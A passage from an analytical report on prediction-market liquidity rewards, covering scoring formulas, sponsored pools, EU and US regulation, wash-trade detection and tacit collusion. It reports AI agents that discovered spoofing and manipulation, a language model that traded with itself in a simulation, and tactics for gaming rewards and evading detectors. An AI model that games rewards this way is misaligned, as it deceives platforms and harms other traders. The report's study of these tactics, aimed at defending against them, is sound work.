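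The final score depends mainly on the weaker side. If the two totals are Q₁ and Q₂ and the midpoint is between 10 and 90 cents, the score is

max( min(Q₁, Q₂), Q₁/3, Q₂/3 ).

A maker with 444 on one side and nothing on the other therefore scores 148. Adding 100 on the empty side would not change the score, since 100 is still less than 148. The second side raises the score only when it exceeds a third of the first, so an agent has a reason to quote either one side or both sides in reasonable balance.

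At prices below 10 cents or above 90 cents, the score is the smaller total, so one-sided quotes earn nothing. The documentation doesn't explain why, but it's probably because one-sided quotes put little money at risk at those prices. For example, someone who bids 4 cents for 1,000 contracts can lose at most $40.

Gemini's *Liquidity Rewards Program* for prediction markets is stricter. It gives a one-sided quote no reward at any price, and it weights each order by 1 divided by its distance raised to a power. If the power is 2, moving from one cent to half a cent quadruples the score, whereas under Polymarket's formula with a 3-cent limit it adds only 56%. Gemini's rule therefore pays more for the tightest quotes, which better-informed traders can most easily exploit.

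Polymarket samples the order book once a minute, up to 1,440 times a day. Because each sample is taken at a random moment within the minute, an agent can't place its orders just before the sample and cancel them just after. During live sports, Polymarket holds a taker's order for a short time before matching it, so a maker's order must stay in the book for the same length of time before it counts. Otherwise, the maker could earn a reward for an order nobody had yet had a chance to accept.

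In each sample, Polymarket divides each maker's score by the total for all makers. It adds up each maker's fractions over the day, scales the sums so that all makers' shares total 100%, and multiplies each share by the pool. It pays at midnight UTC and withholds amounts below $1.

### Two agents and a $1,000 pool

Suppose two agents quote all day on a contract priced at 50 cents, with a maximum distance of 3 cents, and nobody else is eligible. Both quote the same amount on each side, so one side is enough to work out the score.

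| Agent | Contracts on each side | Distance from midpoint | Score | Share of pool | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1 cent | 1,000 × (2/3)² = 444 | 2/3 | $667 |
| B | 2,000 | 2 cents | 2,000 × (1/3)² = 222 | 1/3 | $333 |

B offers twice as many contracts as A but earns half the reward. If B moves to one cent, its score rises to 889 and its reward doubles to $667. If it stays at two cents and doubles its size instead, its reward rises only to $500. It would need 8,000 contracts on each side at two cents to earn $667.

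If B moves closer, it makes a cent less on every contract that trades. If the trades stay the same, the extra $333 covers that loss for up to about 33,000 contracts a day. A will probably respond by moving closer or quoting more. This is the behaviour the designer wants, and the spread will narrow until another step costs more than it earns.

The rule works less well when few makers take part. If the only eligible maker quotes 100 contracts at 2.9 cents from the midpoint, it scores just 0.11 but has a 100% share, so the published formula gives it the whole $1,000 for very little liquidity. Polymarket described the pools in one of its programmes as caps and said that payouts depended on eligible quoting, so it may not always pay out in full. A clearer rule would set a target score, say 600, and pay the whole pool only when the makers' combined score reached it, with a proportional payment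 below that. A and B together would earn the full $1,000, and the lone maker would earn about 19 cents.

With a fixed pool, the platform knows its maximum cost in advance, which it doesn't with a rebate. Choosing the size of the pool is harder. In April 2026, Polymarket offered more than $5 million for sports and esports, with $10,000 for each English Premier League match and $75 for a match in Bolivia's top division. Of the $10,000, $7,200 was for quotes during play, when a goal can make every order out of date at once. In August, Polymarket offered another $1 million for short-term crypto contracts while it changed how they settled, and assigned more than half to contracts lasting five minutes.

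One way to judge such sums is to divide the reward by the amount it saves takers per contract. The result is the number of contracts they have to trade before they save as much as the platform spends. If $10,000 makes trading on that match one cent per contract cheaper, they have to trade a million contracts. If $75 saves them two cents per contract, 3,750 are enough. A small pool on a neglected question can therefore be the better use of money, provided that somebody wants to trade there.

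### Letting users fund the reward

In 2026 Polymarket opened its reward pools to anyone who wanted to add money. Until then, the company had decided which markets received rewards (van Haaster, *Polymarket Opens the Pipes*). Now a user can sponsor any market. In an example from TradeInformer's *What are Sponsor Rewards on Polymarket and how do they work?*, someone who deposits $1,000 and sets a limit of $100 a day funds ten days of extra rewards. Sponsors cannot withdraw their deposits.

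Sponsors earn nothing directly, so most will have another reason to want liquidity. Some want to make a large trade. Van Haaster suggests that someone who wants to trade $50,000 in a thin market might offer makers $100 over five days. Others already have a position and want to sell it. The Defiant's *Polymarket Traders Vote on Jesus' Return* describes a trader who has bought at a low price and pays for liquidity, hoping the market will move to 75% so they can sell at a 50% profit. A charity or a newspaper might simply want a better forecast and have no stake in which way the price moves.

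Reward amounts vary widely. Struct's *Markets with Rewards*, a list of rewarded markets from around April 2026, shows a reward of $152.22 and 15 sponsors for a contract on a ceasefire between the United States and Iran, with $49.2 million traded in a day. A tennis match with only $1.43 million of trading had three sponsors and a reward of $2,404.50. The ceasefire contract hardly needed more liquidity, so its sponsors may have had little effect.

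Sponsorship creates a danger that the original programme did not have. Suppose a contract trades at 50 cents, and Dan has good reason to think it is worth 90. He adds $100 to the pool. Makers compete for it by offering 5,000 contracts at 51 cents, and Dan buys them all for $2,550. If he is right, they are worth $4,500, so the makers have lost $1,950 in return for his $100. Van Haaster reports that a trader gave a similar warning that someone with superior knowledge could sponsor a niche geopolitical market without the other side realising they were at a disadvantage. Makers could protect themselves by treating a sudden reward as a sign that someone informed wants to trade, but then sponsorship would attract less liquidity for honest users too.

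Polymarket is mostly responsible for the design. A sponsor chooses the market, the amount and the number of days, while Polymarket writes the formula, distributes the money and decides whether sponsors may trade in the markets they fund. Dan is responsible for his own trading, including any use of secret information, but he could not have attracted those makers without the scoring rule Polymarket wrote and the feature it chose to offer.

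Banning sponsors from trading would stop Dan, but it would also remove the main reason to sponsor anything. A milder rule would require the platform to show makers how much of the pool came from sponsors, and whether any of those sponsors held a position or had traded in that market during the past day. Polymarket already lets makers separate native from sponsored earnings in their daily totals, but makers see those totals only after they have taken the risk, and the totals don't include the sponsor's position.

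### Europe's market-making agreements

In the European Union, a trader can owe duties as a market maker even if nobody pays for the service. Under Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms and trading venues, firms that use algorithms to pursue a market-making strategy must quote continuously for a set part of the trading day, except in exceptional circumstances, and sign a written agreement with the venue. Article 48 requires the venue to have these agreements and to make sure that enough firms take part. A detailed regulation, RTS 8, sets the tests.

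Under RTS 8, a firm must sign a market-making agreement if it posts qualifying quotes in even one instrument on one venue for at least half of the day's continuous trading hours, on at least half of the trading days in a month. In a month of 20 trading days with eight-hour sessions, that means four hours a day on ten days. Others must be able to trade against the quotes, which must include a price to buy and a price to sell at the same time. The two sizes may not differ by more than 50%, so an offer to buy 1,000 shares could be paired with an offer to sell 700, but not 400.

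The prices must also fall within a maximum spread that the venue sets. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which helps to supervise these rules, concluded that venues must publish a maximum spread for every instrument they offer for algorithmic trading. ESMA's *Trading venues* (2017) explains that firms could not otherwise tell whether they needed an agreement.

Once a firm signs, the agreement sets how long it must quote (*presence*), how much (*size*) and how tightly (*spread*). These are thresholds, unlike Polymarket's sliding score. If the maximum spread were 6 cents, agents A and B would both pass, and A would gain nothing by quoting twice as tightly. RTS 8 lets venues make up for this by reserving rewards for firms that meet stricter standards.

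Signing does not entitle a firm to a reward. ESMA explains that venues must run incentive schemes only for certain instruments, mainly liquid shares, exchange-traded funds and related derivatives that trade in a continuous order book. Venues can add schemes for other products. RTS 8 requires any venue with a scheme to publish the terms and offer the same incentives to every firm that performs equally well on presence, size and spread. The venue may not limit the number of firms in the scheme, though it can restrict payment to those above a threshold announced in advance. Polymarket's programme is at least as open, because every account is automatically eligible under the same formula.

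The two approaches differ most when markets are in trouble. Suppose that news is expected and the next ten minutes are dangerous for anyone with orders in the book. Each minute is worth only 69 cents of a $1,000 daily pool. If A's reward for the day depends on who stays for those ten minutes, Polymarket's formula gives these results:

| | B stays | B leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A stays | $666.67 | $668.98 |
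| A leaves | $662.04 | $666.67 |

A gains at most $4.63 by staying. If the news moves the price from 50 cents to 20 before A can cancel, it loses 29 cents on each of 1,000 contracts, or $290. Ignoring any earnings from the spread, A should leave if it thinks the chance of this is above 1.6%. B will make much the same calculation. If both leave, neither loses any reward, because the final step divides the whole pool among whatever scores remain.

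The European Commission wrote in the preamble to RTS 8 that a scheme may reward firms for quoting in normal conditions but should reward those that supply liquidity in stressed ones, to limit "a sudden and large-scale withdrawal of liquidity". The venue must tell all participants when stressed conditions exist. ESMA's *Incentives to be provided under stressed market conditions by the trading venues* (2018) adds that the incentive need not be money, but that a scheme breaks the rules if it rewards every market maker whether or not they meet the requirements during stress. A venue can set easier quoting requirements in stressed markets, but ESMA does not count that as an incentive.

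A platform could apply the same idea to a daily pool by holding back $300 of the $1,000 for minutes when the price has moved sharply, and dividing it only among the makers who stay. If there were ten such minutes and B stayed too, A would earn $200 from the reserve by keeping its orders in place, so it would be worth taking a much larger risk. If both left, the platform would keep the $300. The platform would need to test the trigger carefully, because a maker should not be able to set it off with a few trades of its own.

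The case for attaching duties to a reward is that traders rely on the quotes being rewarded. Ben sends an order to a venue because its book looks deep. If most of that depth disappears whenever he urgently needs to sell, the displayed orders were misleading, and the platform has spent its money on liquidity for quiet hours, when makers might have quoted anyway. The Commission gives a similar reason in its preamble, saying that contractual obligations should make the "apparent liquidity" in the book more predictable.

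Duties also have drawbacks. A firm that must quote through bad periods will want more money or will quote wider spreads all the time, and a small firm may decide not to take part. RTS 8 therefore excuses firms in a closed list of exceptional circumstances, such as war or a failure of their own systems. The Commission specifically excluded planned announcements, so a central bank's interest-rate decision does not excuse a firm from quoting. Even so, a firm that must be present for only half the day can leave out the hours it expects to be worst, a gap that the stress incentive covers.

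These duties leave another gap for AI agents. They apply to investment firms and to financial instruments such as shares and futures, so they would not ordinarily reach a private person whose agent quotes through a broker's app. Most crypto tokens fall under a separate EU law. A platform that depends on hundreds of such agents for its liquidity could therefore have a deep order book that nobody has promised to maintain. The platform can still write conditions on presence, size and spread into its own terms.

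### Filing the reward with the CFTC

In the United States, a derivatives exchange has to file an incentive programme with the CFTC before launching it. An exchange with a CFTC licence, including a licensed prediction market, is called a *designated contract market*, and its incentive programmes legally count as exchange rules. Under Part 40 of the CFTC's regulations, the exchange can either ask for approval (Regulation 40.5) or certify that the programme complies with the law (Regulation 40.6). If it certifies, it can normally start the programme after ten business days unless the CFTC steps in.

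On 12 August 2026 CFTC staff published Letter 26-23, which sets out what a filing should contain. *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues, 2026) summarises the letter. For the $1,000 pool above, the exchange would have to state the purpose, the start and end dates, the contracts covered, who is eligible, the minimum size and maximum distance, and how the formula turns quotes into money. It would also have to explain how the programme fits the *core principles*, the basic legal duties of every licensed exchange. Staff also want the exchange to identify what behaviour each reward might encourage and design its monitoring to match.

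The market-maker programme at DraftKings Exchange shows why staff want fuller disclosure. According to Chmiel, in May 2026 the public could see the exchange's fees but few details of the programme. Outsiders could not work out from the fees alone what a market maker had to do in return for its benefits. Staff now expect exchanges to post the non-confidential parts of a filing on their websites the day they file.

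Any material change, such as raising the pool to $1,500, widening the maximum distance to 4 cents or extending the programme by a month, needs a new filing and another ten business days. A licensed exchange must file a material change even if its terms reserve a right to change the programme's parameters, as Polymarket's page for perpetual futures does. This makes it slow to adjust a reward in response to how agents behave, so small trials before launch are more useful to a licensed exchange than to an unlicensed one.

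The letter could also affect how an exchange runs those trials. Staff consider sweepstakes and spin-the-wheel offers likely to conflict with the duty to give impartial access, because who benefits depends on luck. Choosing at random which *contracts* carry a reward seems less likely to conflict with that duty, since every maker can see the rewarded contracts and quote in them. An exchange that tests its programme this way should still describe the random choice in its filing.

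Staff also warn against guaranteed profits, unlimited rebates and paying more than is reasonably necessary to achieve the programme's aim. In the earlier example, the exchange could defend paying Ana somewhat more than the $10 she loses on each round trip. But if it promised to cover all her losses, she would have little reason to quote good prices.

Two other parts of the letter matter for AI agents. First, exchanges must charge comparable fees to comparable participants, and staff warn against giving only some of them faster data or better API access. Staff could therefore object to a special interface for a few chosen agent developers. Second, staff suggest controlling rewards that pass through brokers and other intermediaries by limiting them to "non-discretionary" customer orders, which generally means orders that the customer, rather than the broker, has decided on. A user of Public's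 app who approves a fixed plan has probably made that decision. It is less clear who has decided when a broker supplies an agent that picks its own trades, so an exchange that adopts this limit should state whether such orders qualify.

The letter also helps with sponsored rewards. Larsen and colleagues explain that when affiliates or intermediaries fund or deliver an incentive, the exchange should assess whether the arrangement belongs to its own programme and needs a filing. It should also keep enough records and control to show that it meets its duties. The same reasoning would make the exchange answerable for a reward that it calculates and pays with money from an ordinary customer like Dan, even though he is neither an affiliate nor an intermediary. Whether this applies to Polymarket depends on which of its two platforms is involved. Van Haaster describes sponsorship as a feature of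 Polymarket US, which has a CFTC licence, but the documentation for the company's main crypto platform also lists sponsored earnings.

Letter 26-23 is guidance on existing law and creates no new obligations. Separately, the CFTC approved a proposal on 30 July 2026 that would impose binding duties on market makers in the same corporate group as the exchange, according to Willkie's *Potential New Conflicts of Interest Rules for Affiliates of CFTC-Regulated Entities* (2026). Any incentive programme for such a firm would have to require continuous two-sided quotes and set minimum hours, spread limits and consequences for falling short, according to K&L Gates' *Vertical Integration Under Scrutiny* (2026). These requirements are close to Europe's tests of presence and spread, but they would apply only where the exchange has an obvious reason to favour the firm it is paying.

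On 20 August the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, announced plans to amend Part 40 and Part 38, which contains the core principles for exchanges. Cooley's *CFTC’s Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting* reports that the amendments would include consumer protections and clearer expectations for incentive programmes.

On 3 December 2026 the CFTC published a proposal to protect retail traders, titled "Regulation Customer Protection & Identification", as Newsroom America's *CFTC Seeks Public Comment on Rule Amendments to Strengthen Retail Trader Protections* (2026) reports. CoinLab's *CFTC proposes new retail investor protections rule* (2026) says it includes marketing rules and standards for incentive programmes at exchanges, clearing houses and swap trading platforms. The proposal appears to carry out at least part of Selig's plan. But CoinLab's summary mentions changes only to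 Part 39, which covers clearing houses, and does not say what the incentive standards would require or whether they would go into Parts 38 and 40. The public will have 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and the CFTC may change it afterwards. An exchange that launches a reward in the meantime has to file it under the existing rules, and will probably have to revise it if the new standards take effect.

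## Checking whether the reward pays for fake activity

A reward formula counts trades or quotes whether or not anybody wanted them. An owner who tells an agent to earn as much as possible is therefore also telling it, perhaps without realising, to look for activity that has no purpose except collecting the reward.

### How an agent can find a loophole by accident

Suppose Ana gives a learning agent two accounts and tells it to maximise their total earnings, including rewards. The agent tries different ways of trading and keeps whatever raises the total. If its two accounts happen to trade with each other, and the reward exceeds the fees, the total rises and the agent does it more often. It can learn to wash trade this way without being told to and without any concept of a wash trade. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) likewise explains that such agents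 may discover manipulation because they pursue their reward without any awareness of the rules.

This has happened in simulated markets. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a learning agent whose only task was to maximise profit. It discovered *spoofing*, which means placing orders without intending to trade, to move the price. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) cites a 2022 experiment in which an agent learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. These agents learned by trial and error. A language model has probably read that wash trading (trading with oneself) is illegal, but it can still do it by mistake. In *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 was asked to act as an ordinary market maker in a simulation, and it traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. It never did so when the software blocked such orders.

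A person who wash trades on purpose knows the trades are fake, so the threat of a fine may deter them, and their messages may later prove what they were doing. The owner of a learning agent may see only that earnings are going up. A fine will deter that owner only if they check how the agent makes its money, and few private individuals will. If a thousand customers run the same software, their agents may also find the same loophole in the same week. A platform therefore has more to gain from making fake trades unprofitable than from threatening to punish people.

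### When a wash trade pays

A wash trader is both maker and taker, and so pays both fees. Let f₁ and f₂ be the two fees and r the total reward for the trade, each as a percentage of its value. Wash trading pays when

r > f₁ + f₂.

If each side pays a 0.10% fee, the fees total 0.20% of the trade's value. A reward of 0.25% leaves a profit of 0.05%, or $5,000 on $10 million of wash trades. Two accounts, one starting with $50,000 in tokens and the other with $50,000 in cash, can reach that volume with 200 trades back and forth. An agent that trades twice a minute would finish in under two hours, though it would also need $20,000 to cover the fees until the reward arrived.

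The designer has to add up everything that both accounts receive. A reward of 0.15% is less than fees of 0.20%, but if the platform pays it to both the buyer and the seller, the total reward is 0.30%, which is more than the fees.

| Total fees | Reward | Result of $10 million in wash trades |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20% | 0.25%, paid once | $5,000 profit |
| 0.20% | 0.15%, paid once | $5,000 loss |
| 0.20% | 0.15%, paid to each side | $10,000 profit |
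| None | 0.01%, paid once | $1,000 profit |

If the reward jumps at volume targets, the platform should test the condition at the most generous point in the schedule, not at the average rate.

If the platform detects a fraction q of wash trades and refuses to pay for them, the expected reward falls from r to (1 − q)r. With a reward of 0.25% and fees of 0.20%, wash trading becomes unprofitable once q exceeds 20%, so the platform doesn't have to catch most of it. But if trading is free, wash trading stays profitable at any detection rate below 100%, because the trader loses nothing on the trades the platform catches.

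### Quotes that avoid being traded

An agent paid for standing quotes can earn the reward without trading with itself, by keeping orders in the book and avoiding trades that would lose money. Let R be the reward for leaving an order in place for one minute, p the chance that someone trades against it in that minute, and L the average loss if they do. Quoting is profitable when R > pL.

This is why agent A, in the earlier example, had reason to leave the book when news was expected. If it left before every risky moment, it could collect nearly the whole reward while being absent whenever people most needed to trade. Many such moments are easy to predict because elections, kick-offs and economic announcements have published times.

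An agent can also earn rewards while avoiding trades by queuing behind other makers. Many exchanges fill orders at the same price on a first-come, first-served basis. Suppose other makers are already offering to buy 10,000 contracts at 49 cents, and an agent adds an order for 1,000 more. A formula like Polymarket's, which counts only size and distance from the midpoint, scores each of the agent's contracts as highly as theirs. But nobody can sell to the agent until the other 10,000 are gone, and it can cancel when the queue in front of it gets short. If it does, a large seller can sell only 10,000 contracts at that price, although the platform has paid for 11,000 contracts of depth.

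A platform can test for both tactics by measuring what share of each maker's displayed size was still available when a large order arrived or the price moved sharply. Checking the book at random moments doesn't prevent either tactic, because the orders really are there in almost every check. A platform shouldn't necessarily treat a low share as misconduct, since cancelling before bad news is ordinary self-protection. But if makers collect most of the reward without taking any risk, the platform should change the formula, for example by paying more of it during volatile minutes.

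### Wash trading on Polymarket

The most detailed evidence of wash trading on a prediction market comes from *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study by four researchers at Columbia University and Barnard College. They released a first version in November 2025. The revised version analyses every order-book trade on Polymarket from November 2022 to 12 October 2025, a total of 29 billion contracts worth $15.5 billion.

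In one example, two wallets called MAY175 and MAY176 traded the same 7,291 NO contracts, worth about $7,200, back and forth 90 times in half an hour. This added roughly $645,000 to the market's volume. The trading ended when an outsider's order interrupted it, leaving both wallets holding contracts.

Such a pattern is easy to spot, but others use hundreds of wallets, and honest market makers also buy and sell constantly. The researchers' method relies on the idea that wash traders mostly trade with one another. It has three steps:

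1. Each wallet gets a starting score between 0 and 1, equal to the share of its volume in markets where it closed out a position at least once.
2. The score is then adjusted for the company the wallet keeps. Half of the new score is the starting score, and half is the average score of the wallets it traded with, weighted by volume. The calculation repeats until the scores settle.
3. A trade counts as a likely wash trade if both wallets score above a cut-off, which is between 0.8 and 0.99. In each market, the researchers choose the cut-off that best separates a group of wallets trading among themselves from everyone else.

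Two wallets that close every position and trade only with each other both start with a score of 1 and keep it. An honest market maker who closes every position also starts at 1, but if the maker's customers all buy and hold, they start at 0. The maker's final score M and the customers' final score C then satisfy M = ½(1 + C) and C = ½M, which gives M = 2/3 and C = 1/3, so the maker falls below the cut-off.

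By this method, about 24% of all contracts traded were likely wash trades. The share was negligible until mid-2024, began to climb in July, and peaked at nearly 60% of weekly volume in December. It stayed high until late April 2025, fell below 5% over the summer, and rose again to about 20% in early October. Over the whole period, the share was highest in sports markets, at 45%. Among the main categories, it was lowest in crypto markets, at 3%.

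These percentages are shares of contracts rather than money, and many of the suspicious trades were in contracts that cost a fraction of a cent. In a market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's presidential election, traders exchanged 326.5 million contracts for only $2.6 million, and the method flagged 98.5% of those contracts. People who chose such cheap contracts were probably trying to raise Polymarket's displayed volume, which was the number of contracts traded with a dollar sign in front of it.

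The researchers name three conditions that made this possible or worthwhile. Polymarket charged no trading fees at the time, did not check users' identities, and was widely expected to issue a token. Crypto companies often give new tokens to early users according to their past activity, which gives people a reason to inflate it. Polymarket confirmed in October 2025 that it would issue a token. The study doesn't prove that this was the motive, since nobody had yet received anything and the autumn increase began before the announcement. But the cost was so low that even a small chance of a reward could have justified it. One network of 1,028 wallets traded $407 million and lost $511, or about $1.26 per $1 million. At fees of 0.10% a side, the same trading would have cost $2,000 per $1 million.

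No list of proven wash trades exists to test the method against, and Fortune (2025) reports that the researchers stress their figures are estimates. The overall share falls to 18% with a fixed cut-off of 0.99 and rises to 29% with 0.9. However, separate evidence supports the main finding. Direct transfers of money linked the 1,028 wallets, and the method flagged 99.9% of the trades between them without using those transfers. The low figures for summer 2025 are harder to interpret, because wash traders may have stopped or learned to avoid this kind of test.

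*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) gives a much lower figure. Across 600 Polymarket markets, the median share of suspicious trades was 0.97% and the highest was 22.2%. The paper counts only cases where a wallet trades with itself or two wallets quickly reverse a trade, and it describes the result as a lower bound. Its test would miss a chain that Sirolly and colleagues found, in which 16 wallets passed along 95 contracts in 985 steps. The median would be low in any case, because fewer than 10% of markets in the Columbia study had any detected wash trading.

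The crypto derivatives exchange dYdX, whose reward formula Polymarket adapted, had this problem before Polymarket did. When dYdX paid people to use its new blockchain, the research firm Chaos Labs built a filter to detect wash trades. According to Sirolly and colleagues, the filter looked for groups of accounts that traded a lot but transferred little overall, and staff then checked the results manually to avoid penalising honest traders.

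### Has an AI agent done this?

No public case from 2026 documents an AI agent wash trading on its own initiative to collect a platform's reward. The nearest example comes from Agoragentic, a marketplace where agents buy services from one another. The company reported that 30 linked buyer agents made 6,039 purchases in under four hours, all from listings with the same owner. Eight of the buyer accounts were created within 34 seconds. The company's report does not establish whether an agent or a person came up with the scheme.

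*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* found that public records often don't show whether an agent or a person made a trade, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that fake activity isn't happening.

A dispute about Kalshi shows how little outsiders can tell from trading records. *One Size Dominates Kalshi's ETH Perp Volume* (The Defiant, September 2026) examined 120,000 trades in Kalshi's perpetual futures on ether. Nearly half were for the same dollar amount, and these made up 63% of the value. Critics on social media alleged wash trading. Kalshi (2026) denied it, saying it blocks self-trades and pays market makers for standing quotes, not volume. In its example, a firm earns $100,000 a month for keeping buy and sell orders of at least $5,000 each, no more than 0.1% apart, open for 95% of every hour. A market maker who always quoted the minimum would produce many trades of the same size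 without any wash trading.

Kalshi also said that hundreds of different takers had traded with the maker and consistently won, whereas wash traders would expect neither side to profit. The takers' profits don't rule out wash trading, though. Sirolly and colleagues found two linked wallets that bet against each other on a baseball game and held their positions to the end, so one made a large profit and the other an equal loss. The number of takers is better evidence if they are independent of the maker and of each other, which Kalshi and the CFTC can check but the public can't. BigGo Finance's *Kalshi to End Volume Rewards as CFTC Reviews $5 Billion in Ether* (2026) reports that regulators are examining more than $5 billion of the trades.

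If Kalshi's explanation is right, its programme has a different weakness. A slow maker who has to stay in the market will keep losing to faster takers, so part of the monthly fee will end up with the takers. Kalshi was also refunding all the trading fees of members who settle their own trades, which made it cheaper for those members to exploit the maker. Kalshi would in effect be paying for much of this trading volume, even though none of it would be fake.

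Kalshi did pay directly for volume in a separate programme, which began in September 2025. It counted only trades priced between 3 and 97 cents, which excluded the very cheap contracts popular with wash traders on Polymarket. According to BigGo Finance, Kalshi has filed, without giving a reason, to end the programme on or after 13 October 2026.

### Remedies and how agents get around them

The simplest remedy for wash trading is to pay agents for quotes instead of volume. The platform then has to deal with agents that quote only when it is safe, but this is usually a smaller problem because their orders are at least sometimes useful, unlike wash trades.

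A platform that still wants to reward volume can cap each account's reward at the fees the account has paid. No group of accounts can then receive more than it paid, so a wash trader cannot profit from the reward, however many accounts they open. Kalshi's fee refund has a limit of this kind. However, the cap means the platform can offer makers nothing beyond free trading, which may not attract them to a quiet market. The cap also fails if volume brings another benefit, such as a share of a future token or a higher place on the home page.

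A fixed cap per account is much weaker. If the limit is $1,000 a month, a wash trader who makes $5,000 can open more accounts. Limits on a score have the same flaw. In Polymarket's programme for perpetual futures, an account gains nothing from having more than 25% of maker volume. If a maker with 50% split its trading and quotes equally between two accounts, their combined score would be about 1.27 times (2^0.35) as high, assuming that the liquidity score rises in proportion to the amount quoted.

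*Self-trade prevention* rejects or cancels an order that would trade against another order from the same account. It is easy to implement and stops accidental self-trades like those in Nandi and colleagues' simulation, but it does little to stop someone with two accounts. Polymarket has blocked wallets from trading with themselves since April 2023, more than a year before the wash trading began.

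The platform can also link accounts that have the same owner, using identity documents, payments between accounts and account opening times. Identity checks may still miss two friends who agree to trade with each other. With AI agents, the platform is also likely to link accounts that have different owners. Customers of one agent developer may open accounts on the same day, connect from the same servers and trade in almost the same way because they use the same model. A platform that treated them as one owner would withhold rewards from people who had never met. It should therefore look for evidence of shared money or control, and not rely on similar behaviour alone.

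Traders also adapt to detection. Sirolly and colleagues describe a group of 514 wallets that mixed real trades with fake ones and left a few contracts unsold so that their positions never quite closed. The detection method still caught 94% of the trades within the group, but it missed another wallet that held at least 3,000 contracts while trading 6.7 million. An agent that can see which trades earn a reward could search for such gaps automatically. A platform can make this harder by publishing the reward formula but not the exact detection thresholds. Evasion may also make a tactic less useful. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes a 2020 experiment in which spoofing became less effective as it adapted to avoid better detectors.

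Delaying payment gives the platform time to investigate. In the $10 million example, the wash trader must spend $20,000 on fees and then wait, say, 30 days to learn whether the $25,000 reward will arrive. *Clawback*, or demanding the money back after paying it, is less dependable because the owner of an anonymous wallet may have emptied it. Both methods burden honest makers. A small firm may not be able to wait a month for its income, so the platform could pay established makers promptly and hold back more of a new account's reward.

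Sirolly and colleagues suggest judging a market by its *open interest*, the value of contracts that people still hold, because traders can't inflate it indefinitely by reusing the same money. Someone with two accounts could still buy YES in one and NO in the other, but that ties up $1 for every pair. If money costs 5% a year, faking $1 million of open interest for a month costs about $4,200. A reward based on open interest is safe from this tactic only if it pays less than that for the same amount and period.

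Before launch, the platform can also attack its own programme. It could give several different agents two accounts each in a simulated market and tell them to earn as much of the reward as they can. Staff would then check how much of the reward came from activity that helped an independent trader. A successful attack gives the platform something specific to fix. If every attack fails, the platform learns less, because outsiders will make many more attempts once real money is available.

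### What the law says about intent

In the United States, the Commodity Exchange Act prohibits wash trading in the derivatives that the CFTC regulates, including contracts on licensed prediction markets. Exchanges must also monitor trading to prevent manipulation (CFTC notice, Federal Register, 2026). CME Group, which runs the largest American futures exchanges, defines wash trades as ones entered "without the intent to take a bona fide market position" (quoted in Sirolly and colleagues). Its Rule 534 also covers anyone who reasonably should have known that the orders were meant to avoid taking such a position.

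European law puts more weight on a trade's effect. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits trades and orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. A regulator can impose an administrative penalty without proving intent. Criminal penalties, which come under a separate directive, generally require it. Under the Market Abuse Regulation, the trader has a defence if they acted for legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts. The regulation's list of warning signs includes trades that don't change who really owns the asset. The EU's law on crypto-assets, MiCA, contains a similar ban for tokens.

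Both systems look at what the people behind the agent knew and wanted, because neither treats software as a person with intentions of its own. If Ana tells her agent to trade between her two accounts, her intent is clear. If Ben only tells his agent to maximise rewards, and it starts wash trading on its own, an American regulator may struggle to prove that he intended it. The case becomes much stronger if the platform sends Ben a list of the trades and he leaves the agent running. A "should have known" test might apply even before he gets the list, since someone who gives an agent two accounts and a reward for volume has good reason to check what it does. In Europe, the misleading signal could be enough for liability in both cases, although Ben's ignorance might reduce the penalty.

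Language models complicate this by leaving a written record. An agent's log might contain a plan to trade between accounts because the reward exceeds the fees. The plan would be strong evidence that the trades were not accidental, but it would not prove that Ben had read it. Requiring owners to keep such logs would make these cases easier to investigate.

Under its own rules, the platform can refuse to reward any trade between accounts under common control, whatever the intent, and suspend only owners who arranged the trades or ignored a warning. Ben would then lose a reward he hadn't really earned, but the platform wouldn't have to accuse him of fraud.

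## Choosing market rules that make collusion harder

Wash trading requires two accounts with the same owner, but agents with different owners can also distort a market. If each learns not to undercut the other, they can hold prices above the competitive level without making an agreement or exchanging money or messages. Economists call this *tacit collusion*. Among market makers, it appears as a spread that stays wider than their costs and risks require. The law often tolerates tacit collusion among people, so a platform's own rules may be the main protection against it.

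### When collusion lasts

Suppose only two agents are quoting on a contract. If both keep a wide spread, they share the trade and earn $50 each per round. If one narrows its spread slightly, it gets all the trade and earns about $100 in that round. After that, the two keep undercutting each other and neither earns anything again.

Whether undercutting pays depends on how much an agent values later rounds. The *discount factor*, δ, is what a dollar earned in the next round is worth now, so at δ = 0.9 it is worth 90 cents. Colluding for ever is worth 50 + 50δ + 50δ² + …, which adds up to 50/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth 100. Collusion can therefore last if

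50/(1 − δ) ≥ 100, which means δ ≥ 0.5.

Now suppose the platform guarantees that an agent that undercuts will keep all the trade for a second round. Undercutting is then worth 100 + 100δ, and collusion can last only if

50/(1 − δ) ≥ 100 + 100δ, which simplifies to δ² ≥ 0.5, or δ ≥ 0.71.

An agent with a discount factor of 0.6 would do best to collude under the first rule and to undercut under the second, although nobody has changed the agent. Adding agents has a similar effect, because each one's share of the collusive profit is smaller. If n agents share the $100 and whoever undercuts keeps all the trade for k rounds, the condition is δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. It gives these minimum discount factors:

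| Agents | Undercutter keeps the trade for 1 round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The thresholds are easier to meet than they look. If a round lasts one second, a dollar in the next round is worth almost exactly a dollar now, so a patient agent meets every threshold in the table. A guarantee therefore has to last a meaningful amount of real time. The chance that the market will end before the next round also limits δ. If a contract has a 10% chance of settling by then, δ cannot be above 0.9, so collusion is harder to sustain just before settlement.

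The condition shows when collusion can last, but not how two programs would ever arrive at it. That has to be tested by experiment.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

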